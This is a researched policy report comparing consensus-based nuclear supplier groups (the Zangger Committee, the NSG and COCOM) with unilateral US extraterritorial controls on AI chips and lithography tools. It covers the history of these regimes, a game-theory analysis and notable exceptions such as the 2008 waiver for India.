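# Consensus supplier groups and unilateral extraterritorial controls: nuclear exports, COCOM and AI chips

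## Why suppliers need each other, and two ways to bind them

Export controls are government rules on which goods and know-how may leave the country and who may receive them. In June 2026, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) described them as instruments for overseeing trade in military items and in civilian items that can also help make weapons. The United States has kept such controls in peacetime since the 1940s. It aimed them first at the Soviet bloc, later at the spread of nuclear weapons, and in recent years at China's access to advanced computer chips and the machines that make them.

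A country that makes a dangerous technology rarely remains the only maker for long, so it has to take the others into account. The makers can agree on shared rules. Nuclear exporters have done this since the 1970s in the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where a decision passes only if no member objects. Alternatively, the strongest maker can write its own rule and apply it to goods and firms outside its territory, as the United States does with AI chips and chipmaking tools. COCOM, the Western embargo committee of the Cold War, fell between these two approaches, since its members agreed on control lists unanimously but under American pressure.

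### Licences, lists and goods with two uses

An export licence is a government's permission to sell a particular item to a particular buyer for a particular purpose. Most goods don't need one. A control list specifies those that do, usually by technical measurements, which can be very detailed. For example, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) reports a change to its entry on turboexpanders, machines that cool gas by letting it expand through a turbine. Members lowered the range of outlet temperatures that the entry covers and added helium.

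Governments also list buyers. The US Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive specified goods without a licence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, the first Trump administration relied mostly on this method and added some Chinese firms, including Huawei, to the list.

Dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons or military uses, cause most of the trouble. The American statute also counts terrorism and law enforcement uses, according to *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023). The same AI chip, for example, can train a translation program or help design a missile. A ban on selling chips or machine tools blocks a great deal of ordinary trade, unlike a ban on howitzers, which few civilian customers want. COCOM's members fought hardest over their Industrial List, which covered dual-use equipment,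 according to *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (Lipson, 1999).

Re-export means sending a controlled item from the country that first received it to another country. A licence that ignores re-export covers only the first transfer, so suppliers attach conditions to later ones. The Zangger Committee's terms, which appear in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), are typical. The buyer of a listed nuclear item may not pass it to a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) unless that state accepts safeguards on the item, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

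### Damming half the river

After the Second World War, the United States was the leading supplier of many goods, and in some sectors the only one, so it could deny them to an adversary more or less alone. That changed in the 1950s and 1960s as other countries rebuilt their industries. Casey writes that American officials and firms began to worry that controls without allied support would fail and would also hurt US interests. By 1969, Congress required the president to consider whether a good was available elsewhere before restricting it.

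William Reinsch once worked on these controls at the US Commerce Department. In *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!*, a 2023 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), he repeats a successor's comparison of unilateral controls to damming half the river. When one supplier forbids sales, another can make them instead, which the trade calls backfill.

The comparison is a little too harsh. Casey points out that taking one seller out of the market may still raise the price, which leaves the control weakened but not useless. Some controls also have other aims, such as showing disapproval or keeping a government's own firms out of a trade it finds repugnant, like selling voice-print analysers to states that jail dissidents. Backfill matters less for those aims than for keeping a technology out of a buyer's hands, where it is the most important factor.

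### Three suppliers and one buyer

An example with invented numbers shows why suppliers need each other. Countries A, B and C can each make an item that one buyer wants. The order brings a profit of 12, which the willing sellers split equally. If the buyer gets the item, each country loses security worth 8, whoever made the sale. If all three refuse, each gets 0. The table gives the result for C. Its last column adds a penalty of 7 for selling, discussed below.

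| What A and B do | C refuses | C sells | C sells and pays a penalty of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 0 | 12 − 8 = +4 | −3 |
| One sells | −8 | 6 − 8 = −2 | −9 |
| Both sell | −8 | 4 − 8 = −4 | −11 |

Without a penalty, C does better in every row by selling. If A and B hold back, C takes the whole order and gains 4. If either of them sells, the harm occurs anyway, and selling at least earns C a share of the money. A and B face the same payoffs, so all three sell and each ends at −4, although if all had held back, each would have ended at 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

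The less C fears the buyer, the more tempting it is to sell alone. If C's harm rises to 15, selling alone brings 12 − 15 = −3, so C will refuse as long as the others do. It will still sell once another supplier does, because refusing no longer prevents the harm. If the harm falls to 3, C gains 9 by selling alone. An embargo is therefore weakest at the supplier with the least to fear, and real suppliers rarely fear a buyer equally. Reiners (2026) writes in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that European capitals do not share Washington's interest in undermining China's AI sector.

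One remedy is a mutual promise not to sell. A one-time promise with no enforcement doesn't change the payoffs in the table, so C still gains 4 by breaking it. But suppose the buyer returns every year with the same order, and A and B resume selling permanently once they catch C cheating. Cheating then gives C 4 this year and −4 in every later year, compared with 0 every year if it keeps the promise. If C values each year's result at a fraction d of the previous year's, cheating is worth 4 − 4d/(1 − d) in total. This is negative when d is above one half, so a moderately patient supplier keeps its promise.

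The threat of future retaliation works only if the other suppliers find out about a sale. That is one reason Zangger Committee members send each other confidential annual returns on their exports and licences to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The buyer also has to come back for further orders. A weapons programme may need only one enrichment plant, and the threat is probably a weak deterrent against filling a single large order of that kind.

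The other remedy is a penalty from the strongest supplier. Suppose A announces that any country that sells will lose 7 in its trade with A. C is then worse off selling than refusing whatever B does, so it refuses without needing to trust B. The penalty must be above 6 to work in every case. A penalty of 5 would stop C from selling alone but not from following B into the market, because −7 is still better than −8.

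Penalties have two weaknesses that the mutual promise lacks. First, C can shrink the penalty by finding other customers and other sources of parts, and once the loss is down to 3, selling alone is profitable again. Second, nobody penalizes A, so if B and C obey, A can take the whole order unless its own fear of the buyer or its own laws hold it back. This is a current concern in the chip trade. Reiners describes how Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip designer Nvidia, persuaded President Trump to relax enforcement of the controls on Nvidia's chips. Meanwhile, Congress was considering the MATCH Act, a bill that would hold the Dutch toolmaker ASML to the same limits as its US competitors, under threat of US sanctions.

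Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which remedy explains real cooperation. Lipson describes one theory in which a dominant state that needs help in denying a technology will "either bribe or force" the others to join in, and another in which states with common interests build institutions to solve the problem together. Policy tends to mix the two. In December 2024 the Biden administration greatly widened the foreign direct product rule, which controls some foreign-made goods because US technology, software or equipment went into making them. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* lists the exemptions and incentives that the same package offered countries. McGuire (2025), testifying to a House committee, judged the extraterritorial controls effective and urged Washington to suspend key allies' exemptions until they match US restrictions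 in full.

Both designs address the same commercial grievance. Exporters accept losing a sale much more readily if their rivals lose it too. The Zangger Committee's founders wanted to meet their treaty duties "on a basis of fair commercial competition". The Nuclear Suppliers Group promises its members a level playing field, and so does the April 2026 text of the MATCH Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

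### Who supplies what

Which remedy is available depends on who the suppliers are, and here the nuclear and chip trades differ sharply.

Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of uranium-235, the form that most reactors burn. Enrichment raises that share to around 3 to 5 per cent for ordinary power reactors and to about 90 per cent for a bomb, and the same kind of centrifuge can do both. Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium from used fuel, and the plutonium can go into new fuel or a weapon. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines treat both technologies as particularly sensitive. Four companies do nearly all the world's commercial enrichment: Rosatom (Russia), Urenco (Britain, the Netherlands and Germany), Orano (France) and CNNC (China). France and Russia run the main commercial reprocessing plants. No Western group could close this market alone, so a workable rule has to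 include Russia and China. Most members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group are also large importers of nuclear goods, and they have to give the same assurances as non-members when they buy.

Nvidia and other American firms lead in designing AI processors, but chips are made mostly in Asia. Logic chips, which do the computing, come from Taiwanese and South Korean plants, according to Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence*, and Japan has recently joined them. South Korea and Japan also make memory chips, as do some plants in China. Taiwan's TSMC had a record 72.5 per cent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts South Korea's Samsung at 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC at 5.4.

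Fabrication depends in turn on specialised tools, many of them American and Japanese. The hardest to replace are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. ASML is the only company that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which print the finest patterns. It also leads in the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. China is trying to become a supplier of lithography machines. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reported in July that China had begun producing an advanced kind of DUV machine. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese output at only five lithography machines a year, against ASML's 130, and says a Chinese EUV prototype has yet to make a chip. In October Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*,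 still saw a large gap with ASML.

The most important makers are thus a few American allies, as Reinsch noted with some relief, and a US penalty can reach them. That advantage may be weakening further down the supply chain. When the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* concluded that Huawei could not fill in for Nvidia in the short term. But by June 2026, the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* was estimating that China's several hundred DUV machines would almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end processor dies that year for Huawei to package. The institute is arguing for tighter controls and has reason to stress the danger, though the capacity would matter even if the true figure were much lower.

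### The designs, and how to judge them

The table below compares the main designs. Lipson puts COCOM's membership at 17 by the end, and the membership figure for its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, comes from Reinsch in 2023.

| Design | Years | Members | Decision rule | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee | 1971– | 39 | Consensus, not legally binding | Non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT |
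| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975– | 48 | Consensus | No named country |
| US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act | 1978– | United States alone | National law | Buyers of US nuclear supplies |
| COCOM | 1949–1994 | 17 | Unanimity | Soviet bloc, China and other communist states |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996– | 42 | Consensus on lists, national licensing | No named country |
| US chip and tool controls | 2022– | United States, with some allies matching | National rules with extraterritorial reach | Chiefly China |

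We can compare the two ways of binding suppliers on three measures. The first is compliance, which is whether supplier governments and firms refuse the sales that the rule forbids. A rule can have full compliance and still fail if the buyer learns to make the item at home.

A durable rule both lasts and adapts, but a design can achieve one without the other. Russia belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and to Wassenaar, and SIPRI reports that it has been using its veto in both to keep new items off the control lists. The groups survive, but their lists may fall behind the technology, although they can still change, as the turboexpander change shows. A single government can update a national rule quickly, but the next government can drop it just as quickly.

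Resentment here means what other states do because they object. Complaints count for little until they lead to a formal protest, a refusal to join, a retaliatory control or a programme to do without the supplier's parts. For example, the Dutch government has formally rejected the MATCH Act, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passes, the Dutch will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU. These details come from Ma (2026), *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with strong reason to play up the quarrel, but the article takes them from Reuters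 and Bloomberg. The Dutch response counts as resentment even if ASML continues to obey every rule in force.

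## How the nuclear supplier groups agree on rules and apply them

### An undefined phrase in the treaty

The nuclear groups' rules start from Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in March 1970. Each party undertakes not to supply certain goods to non-nuclear-weapon states for peaceful purposes unless IAEA safeguards apply. Some of these goods are nuclear materials: natural or depleted uranium, thorium, and the "special fissionable" materials, which are plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. The rest are equipment and materials "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce special fissionable material.

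The IAEA's Statute already defined the nuclear materials, but nobody had defined "especially designed or prepared". A complete reactor qualifies. Pumps and zirconium tubes are harder to classify because chemical plants buy them too. A country that read the phrase narrowly could sell such items without safeguards and take business from a country that read it broadly.

Between 1971 and 1974, officials from 15 actual or potential supplier states met in Vienna to agree on how to interpret the treaty, which some of the states had joined and others expected to join. Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, chaired the meetings, and the committee was named after him. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, the members agreed that their decisions would not be legally binding, and in 1972 they reached consensus on two memoranda.

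The final texts appear in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974), document INFCIRC/209. Memorandum A covers nuclear material and exempts small exports, such as less than 500 kilograms of natural uranium to one country in a year. Memorandum B covers equipment and often uses measurements to define what the vague phrase includes. It covers reactors unless they are designed to produce no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. It covers zirconium tubes if they were designed for such a reactor, the quantity exceeds 500 kilograms and the metal contains less than one part hafnium to 500 parts zirconium. Hafnium absorbs neutrons, so reactor builders need zirconium that is almost free of it.

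Other entries gave little detail. For enrichment, the memorandum listed only equipment especially designed or prepared to separate uranium isotopes. An annex clarified that this meant each major item especially designed or prepared for the separation process, which would have been very little help to a manufacturer of centrifuge parts.

Members call this the trigger list, because exporting an item on it triggers a demand for safeguards. They attached three conditions to sales to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty. The buyer must not divert the nuclear material to explosives, must accept IAEA safeguards on that material, and must apply the same terms to any re-export. Because the safeguards are tied to the import, a buyer could accept inspections at an imported reactor while running a home-built one without them.

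### How a non-binding decision becomes law

The committee has no power to legislate, so its members first exchanged notes in which each government declared that it would apply the memoranda through its own export law. Most then wrote to the IAEA's Director General. On 22 August 1974 eight governments, including the American, British and Soviet ones, sent letters that were identical except for the country's name. West Germany and the Netherlands sent a version that left out any commitment under the treaty. Poland followed in September with a letter "in the same terms", according to the IAEA's *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974). The agency circulated the letters to its members but had no role in approving them.

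The memoranda let each government decide how to interpret and carry out its commitment. The common list is a minimum, because the memoranda also let a government demand safeguards on additional items. On the same day, the United States announced that it already did so.

The weak point is the last step, when a government has to change its own law. In January 1978, when a larger set of suppliers used the same letter-writing method for new guidelines, Belgium, Japan and Switzerland each sent a second letter to say they could not yet fully apply the rules on technology because they lacked the necessary laws (IAEA, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export*, 1978, INFCIRC/254). The United States has also had long delays. In 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, issued a rule to carry out Nuclear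 Suppliers Group decisions from 2012 and 2013, and some from 2005.

The Zangger Committee still revises its list and admits new members by consensus. In 2003 the United States would not agree to admit Belarus, citing concerns about its non-proliferation record, and Belarus became a member only in 2011, according to NTI's *Zangger Committee (ZAC)*. Even after reaching consensus, members may not all act at once. When 32 member governments wrote to the IAEA in November 1999 about an updated list, China and Russia did not join them at that time. Apart from the annual returns, members have no formal way to check on one another, and the committee cannot enforce its rules.

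### India's test and the London talks

On 18 May 1974, while the committee was finishing its work, India exploded a nuclear device. It had extracted the plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water (Louis Reitmann, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, 2025). The reactor had no safeguards, partly because Canada had agreed to supply it before the IAEA existed.

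That detail comes from *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a study based on British government files, some only recently released. Stewart traces the idea of a new suppliers' meeting to a discussion that July between Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, and his planning staff. They could have built on the Zangger Committee, but France, a major exporter, was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it regarded as discriminatory. Charles Van Doren, a senior American official, told the British that the committee's association with the treaty had made its approach unacceptable to France.

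The United States therefore invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany to talks that had no formal tie to the treaty. The seven began meeting in London in 1975, and the group had grown to 15 by the time it published its rules. Members hesitated to invite Australia, which could sell uranium, because they feared they would then have to invite South Africa, Niger and Gabon as well. They also discussed bringing in "customer" countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but did not decide.

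The members agreed on most points quickly and adopted much of the Zangger list. They had kept the talks secret, but press leaks made the group look like a cartel, and industry needed to know the rules. So in January 1978 all 15 governments wrote to the IAEA, which published the guidelines the next month.

The guidelines covered sales to every non-nuclear-weapon state, including those inside the treaty. For an agreed period of at least 20 years, a country that bought an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant had to accept safeguards on any plant of the same type that it later built. For example, a buyer that started up an imported centrifuge plant in 1980 and a second centrifuge plant in 1995 could not keep inspectors out of the second by claiming to have designed it alone, because the suppliers would presume that it used the imported technology. The buyer also needed the supplier's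 consent to enrich uranium above 20 per cent. The members promised only to "exercise restraint" in deciding whether to sell such plants.

### What the French veto stopped

Britain, Canada and the United States had wanted to go much further and make full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear activities, a condition of every sale. Safeguards would then also have covered reactors that the buyer built itself. Before the September 1975 meeting, British officials counted four of the seven suppliers in favour and two more that would agree if France did.

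France would not agree to require full-scope safeguards on all nuclear sales. Its officials had told the Americans before the talks began that they would not agree to create institutions, because they wanted to avoid a nuclear version of COCOM. They were willing to harmonise rules so that suppliers did not compete by offering laxer terms. Britain explored a substitute for full-scope safeguards known as "contamination", under which any facility that handled safeguarded material would itself come under safeguards. Britain hoped the French would find this almost as unattractive and settle for full-scope safeguards only on sales of sensitive equipment and technology, but they did not accept that either.

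The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted suppliers to require full-scope safeguards, but France, a Western government, was blocking the rule. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Poland all sent the IAEA extra letters in January 1978 in support of such safeguards, and Czechoslovakia and Poland had already decided to supply listed items only on that condition. France could go on blocking the rule because any change to the published guidelines needed unanimous consent.

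The full group met on 20 and 21 September 1977 and did not meet again until March 1991. Stewart attributes the gap mainly to France's refusal, but by his own evidence the United States also bore a large share of the responsibility. President Carter, who took office in January 1977, cared most about stopping reprocessing. His administration started an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle and preferred not to hold another suppliers' meeting until the study ended. Joseph Nye, the official in charge of non-proliferation, later told Stewart that the study had kicked the question of full-scope safeguards "into the long grass".

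France was also less firm about meetings than about safeguards. In 1977 it said it would oppose another meeting because developing countries would suspect the suppliers of ganging up on them. But according to a British record from May 1978, France said it would not stand in the way if there was a general wish to meet. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union had all pushed for more meetings. The veto itself blocked one rule, and the other members could probably have kept the forum going for everything else if the United States had wanted it.

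France did make concessions outside the group. It tightened the safeguards on a reprocessing plant it had agreed to sell to Pakistan and then, under American pressure, agreed to cancel the sale. But Pakistan was already working on enrichment as well.

### Pakistan's inverters

Pakistan's enrichment programme, run by A. Q. Khan, who later sold the technology to other countries, mainly bought dual-use parts that the trigger list did not cover, such as inverters. An inverter controls the frequency of an electricity supply and so the speed of a motor. Lifts and many factory machines use them, but gas centrifuges need inverters that run at an unusually high frequency because their rotors spin so fast. The London group had discussed such "grey area" goods but never seriously tried to agree on controls.

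As early as 1976, Britain knew that Pakistan might be looking for inverters and inferred that it was building centrifuges, but acting on this was difficult. In October 1978 a British trade official wrote that he had strong misgivings about how controls would affect ordinary trade, but accepted that there was no other practical way to stop the export in question. He assumed that Britain would refuse future licences only for inverters that could be used with centrifuges and were likely to be.

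To prevent backfill, Britain had to ask other governments one by one to follow suit. It sorted them by what their industries could do:

| British assessment | Countries | Approached? |
|---|---|---|
| Made suitable inverters | United States, West Germany, Netherlands, France, Switzerland | Yes |
| Could probably make them | Canada, Japan, Australia, Austria, Sweden, Italy | Yes |
| Could make them if they wished | Soviet Union, Eastern Europe, China, India, Pakistan, Spain, South Korea, Iran, Israel, South Africa, Brazil | No |

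Some countries adopted controls on dual-use goods over the following years, but coverage varied widely. According to Stewart, Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978, when Britain was still making its first approaches.

Stewart argues that if the suppliers had kept meeting, they would probably have coordinated controls on such goods. This argument is more convincing for a shared list than for shared intelligence. Britain would have had reasons to avoid discussing Pakistan's purchases even in a group that met every month, because it feared that Moscow would exploit the affair to draw Pakistan closer and because France preferred informal contacts. Those reasons apply less to a general list, since the members could have added high-frequency inverters without naming Pakistan, revealing what British intelligence knew or discussing the case at all.

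In 1981 Britain proposed controls on centrifuge components in the Zangger Committee instead. British officials argued that the committee had more members and a basis in the treaty, and would attract less criticism from developing countries. The committee added detail on centrifuge equipment in 1984, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. But its mandate covered only goods "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, which excludes ordinary industrial inverters.

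### What changed in 1991 and 1992

The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme gave suppliers a strong reason to meet again. Iraq had bought dual-use goods that no supplier group controlled and used them to make equipment that was on the trigger list. Requiring full-scope safeguards would not have prevented this, because Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had already promised to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. Its purchases were an argument for the dual-use list. The argument for full-scope safeguards rested on India and Pakistan, which were outside the treaty.

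The obstacle to full-scope safeguards disappeared because France changed its foreign policy. With the Cold War over, its objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty made less sense and was hurting its credibility on disarmament. By March 1991 it had told other governments that it was ready to change its position on full-scope safeguards, and it joined the treaty in August 1992. All the group's members were then parties, so the rule would not disrupt trade among them.

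Most had also already adopted some version of the rule, including the United States in its 1978 law. British officials noted that the terms varied and that implementation had been "patchy". In 1990 a committee of the treaty's review conference had recommended the same condition, which gave it support beyond the suppliers. The group's 1992 decision therefore made a common practice the group's standard, and members gave up fairly little by agreeing to it. Stewart's account contains little evidence that years of persuasion inside the group had won France over.

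The members met in The Hague in March 1991 and set up a working group on dual-use goods. The meeting was officially informal, partly to satisfy Moscow, which had wanted major customers such as India to attend. The working group met four times in nine months and reached a consensus by February 1992. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the group, later disputed accounts that Iraq had suddenly revealed the dual-use problem, though he credited the Gulf War with much of the support for a quick agreement.

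The members adopted both the dual-use controls and the full-scope rule at a meeting in Warsaw that ended on 3 April 1992. They allowed exceptions to the full-scope rule for reactor safety and for existing contracts. The table shows how the rules had grown since 1974.

| | Zangger Committee, 1974 | London guidelines, 1978 | Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers affected | Non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty | All non-nuclear-weapon states | All non-nuclear-weapon states |
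| What safeguards must cover | The supplied material, or the material used or made with supplied equipment | The same, plus later plants that copy supplied sensitive technology | All present and future nuclear activities |
| Dual-use goods | No controls | No controls | Separate list and guidelines |
| What members tell each other | Annual returns on exports and licences | Consultation as needed | Notices of refused dual-use exports, and consultation before approving the same sale |

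### The dual-use list and denial notices

The trigger list is illustrative, and governments use its definitions and notes to decide whether an item belongs on it. The dual-use list is meant to be exact. Its entries give technical details and cover only goods that members consider "significant" and "controllable", according to the group's account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

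National technical experts draft a change to the lists or propose removing an item that has become too widely available to control. Diplomats and officials then discuss it in the Consultative Group, which meets at least twice a year, and the annual plenary adopts it if no member objects. Each government still has to amend its national list. A review that ended in 2013 produced 54 amendments. The group posts changes on its website every year and sends them to the IAEA for publication every three years. It has no secretariat, so Japan's mission in Vienna handles the documents and the United States runs the information system.

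Licensing also remains national. The group doesn't decide on applications collectively, so one member can't veto another's sale. In 1992 the members agreed to notify each other when they refuse a dual-use export. A member that later receives an application for the same item and the same buyer must consult the government that refused before it approves the sale. The Arms Control Center calls this the "no undercut" policy and says its purpose is to let other members refuse as well. After consulting, a government may still decide that the sale is safe and approve it.

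In the earlier example of three suppliers, this procedure helps with detection. If A refuses an order and sends a notice, C is supposed to tell A that it is considering the sale before accepting the order. A can then object, and C knows that A may remember this when the next order comes. This is much weaker than a penalty, and it depends on some member refusing first. If the buyer approaches the most lenient member first, there is no notice to consult about.

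By 1994 members were worried about delays in circulating notices and moved to a computerised system. More recently, according to Reitmann, members have shared less information as relations between them have worsened, because they are reluctant to give sensitive details to geopolitical rivals.

### One order, from application to decision

In a hypothetical case, an American company receives an order for 50 high-frequency inverters from a trading firm. The firm's country is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it is not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and does not follow the group's guidelines.

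The company first compares the inverters with the US control list. If their performance falls below the limits in the entry, it can usually ship them without a nuclear licence. But since 2004 the group's guidelines have included a catch-all, under which national law should require permission for unlisted goods that are or may be intended for a nuclear weapons programme. If the government warned the company about this buyer, even inverters below the limits could therefore need a licence.

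These inverters are on the list, so the company applies to the Commerce Department, which handles dual-use nuclear goods in the United States, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The guidelines in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019) set out what the officials should obtain:

- a statement from the end user of what the inverters are for and where they will be;
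- an assurance that neither they nor any copies will go to nuclear explosives or to nuclear plants without safeguards;
- a promise to seek American consent before any re-export, because the country does not follow the guidelines.

A trading firm is unlikely to use 50 inverters itself, so the officials ask who the real customer is. The firm names a factory that makes high-speed grinding machines.

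The officials now have to judge the risk. They consider whether the country accepts full-scope safeguards and has effective export controls of its own. They check whether the inverters suit grinding machines and whether 50 is a sensible number for a factory of that size. They also look for any history of secret procurement. When they search the group's refusals, they find that Germany refused the same model to the same factory six months earlier.

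The United States must now consult Germany. If Germany explains that the factory's address was an empty building, the United States will almost certainly refuse the licence and send its own notice. If Germany was concerned about a partner company that has since left the project, the United States may approve it. A licence for the inverters would also cover the minimum technology and software needed to install, run and repair them, but not the source code.

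After a refusal, the factory may try a Japanese supplier. Japan's officials should find the notices and consult before approving anything. A government outside the group has no such duty. As Reitmann points out, many non-members apply the guidelines in their own laws. Some of the largest shipping hubs are among them, but nobody in the group checks whether non-members follow the guidelines.

An order for complete centrifuges would face much stricter requirements, because they are on the trigger list. In Britain, the Export Control Joint Unit would assess the application with nuclear specialists in the energy department, according to *Export of nuclear equipment, material and technology*, the British government's guidance for exporters. The buyer's government would have to give formal assurances against explosive use, protect the plant physically and accept full-scope safeguards. Enrichment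 equipment is subject to further conditions, such as an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. Even if the buyer met every condition, the exporting government could grant a licence only if it was satisfied that the sale would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, under a principle that the group adopted in 1994.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group asks its members to show particular restraint over sensitive exports to a country where companies are subject to active dual-use denial notices from more than one member. So the German and American notices refusing inverters to one factory could count against its whole country when that country tries to buy an enrichment plant.

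## How well the nuclear groups have held, and who resents them

The full-scope rule of 1992 mainly affected India, Pakistan and Israel, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty already required nearly every other buyer to accept such safeguards. According to NTI, members have applied the rule except in some Russian and Chinese sales to India and Pakistan and a 2008 waiver for India. These exceptions are few, but India and Pakistan were the main markets that the rule closed, and members ended up supplying both.

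### Russian fuel for Tarapur

Tarapur, north of Mumbai, has two small American-built reactors under IAEA safeguards. The United States had stopped supplying their fuel because of a law it passed in 1978. In 2000 Russia agreed to sell India about 58 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for them, and the fuel arrived early in 2001.

India accepted safeguards at Tarapur but not at all its nuclear plants, so Russia needed an exception to sell the plant fuel. It relied on the safety exception, which allowed a transfer in exceptional cases if a safeguarded plant needed it to operate safely. The argument was weak because an operator that runs short of fuel can shut the reactor down. At a meeting in December 2000, nearly all the other members objected that the sale would be inconsistent with Russia's commitments. The United States protested publicly after the delivery, but the group had no penalty to impose.

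The criticism may still have had some effect. Russia turned down another Indian request in 2004, citing the group's rules. It sold India more fuel in 2006 under the same exception, but by then the United States was itself trying to reopen nuclear trade with India.

Russia was also building two reactors at Kudankulam in southern India under an agreement that the Soviet Union had signed in 1988. Because the agreement was older than the 1992 rule, Russia could claim the exception for existing contracts. NTI describes such contracts as older than the group itself, which is wrong for this one.

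### China's reactors at Chashma

China joined the group in 2004. It had already built one power reactor at Chashma, in Pakistan's Punjab province, and had agreed to build a second. The other members accepted that it would finish the second under that earlier agreement.

By 2010 Chinese companies were preparing to build a third and a fourth reactor at Chashma in Pakistan. China argued that an agreement it had made with Pakistan in 2003, before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, also covered these reactors. American officials replied that China had not mentioned any further reactors when it joined, so it needed an exemption, which would require consensus. China did not ask for one. In May 2010 its foreign ministry called the group an important mechanism and described China's own nuclear export controls as stringent. Members discussed the sale at their plenary in New Zealand that June but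 took no decision. The third reactor started up in 2016 and the fourth in 2017. China has since supplied two larger reactors near Karachi, and work on a fifth at Chashma began at the end of 2024.

The Chinese argument damaged the rule more than the Russian one did, because it has no obvious limit. If a general agreement from 2003 covers every reactor that China and Pakistan later decide to build, China is permanently exempt from the rule when it supplies reactors to Pakistan. The group could not formally reject that reading without China's consent.

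### The waiver for India

In July 2005 President George W. Bush promised India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, that he would seek changes to US law and international rules to allow full civil nuclear trade. Weiss, in *U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation* (2007), gives several motives: some officials saw India as a counterweight to China, the US nuclear and defence industries stood to gain, and years of American pressure had failed to reverse India's weapons programme. The main objection, Weiss writes, was that importing fuel for its power stations would let India keep more of its own limited uranium for bombs.

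The group, which by then had 45 members, failed to agree at a first meeting in August 2008. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance. They wanted a halt to trade if India tested another weapon, a ban on sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology, and regular reviews. The Bush administration lobbied them hard, and Condoleezza Rice, the Secretary of State, was among those who made calls. On 5 September India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued a statement repeating that India would voluntarily refrain from testing. The last holdouts gave way, and the members adopted the waiver on 6 September.

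The waiver lets members supply India's civilian nuclear plants that are under IAEA safeguards, even though its military plants are not. In return, India promised to separate the two kinds of plant, sign an Additional Protocol, continue its testing moratorium and follow the group's guidelines. Members agreed to meet if any of them thought circumstances called for consultations, but the resisting states did not get an automatic cutoff after a test. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* concluded in 2012 that the decision had left nuclear trade with India "almost entirely up to individual governments".

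The resisting states won one of their earlier demands in 2011, when the members agreed that buyers of enrichment and reprocessing technology must belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a condition that excludes India.

Other suppliers benefited from the waiver before the United States did. France signed a cooperation agreement with India on 30 September 2008, and the French company AREVA then supplied 300 tonnes of uranium. Russia signed its own agreement that December. American companies had still not begun nuclear trade with India by mid-2012, partly because a 2010 Indian law made reactor suppliers liable for damage from accidents. Some governments were more cautious than the waiver required. Australia, for example, agreed to sell India uranium only in July 2026 (Dutta, 2026, *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*).

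### India's application to join

The United States has backed full membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group for India since November 2010. India applied in May 2016, and Pakistan applied soon afterwards. The group considers whether an applicant belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but does not require it. China wanted to make it a requirement, or at least to agree first on criteria for all applicants outside the treaty, which would have tied India's case to Pakistan's. Several other members also had doubts, and the June 2016 plenary in Seoul ended without agreement. Later that year Rafael Grossi, a recent chair of the group, circulated a draft list of commitments that applicants outside the treaty could make, but the members still did not agree.

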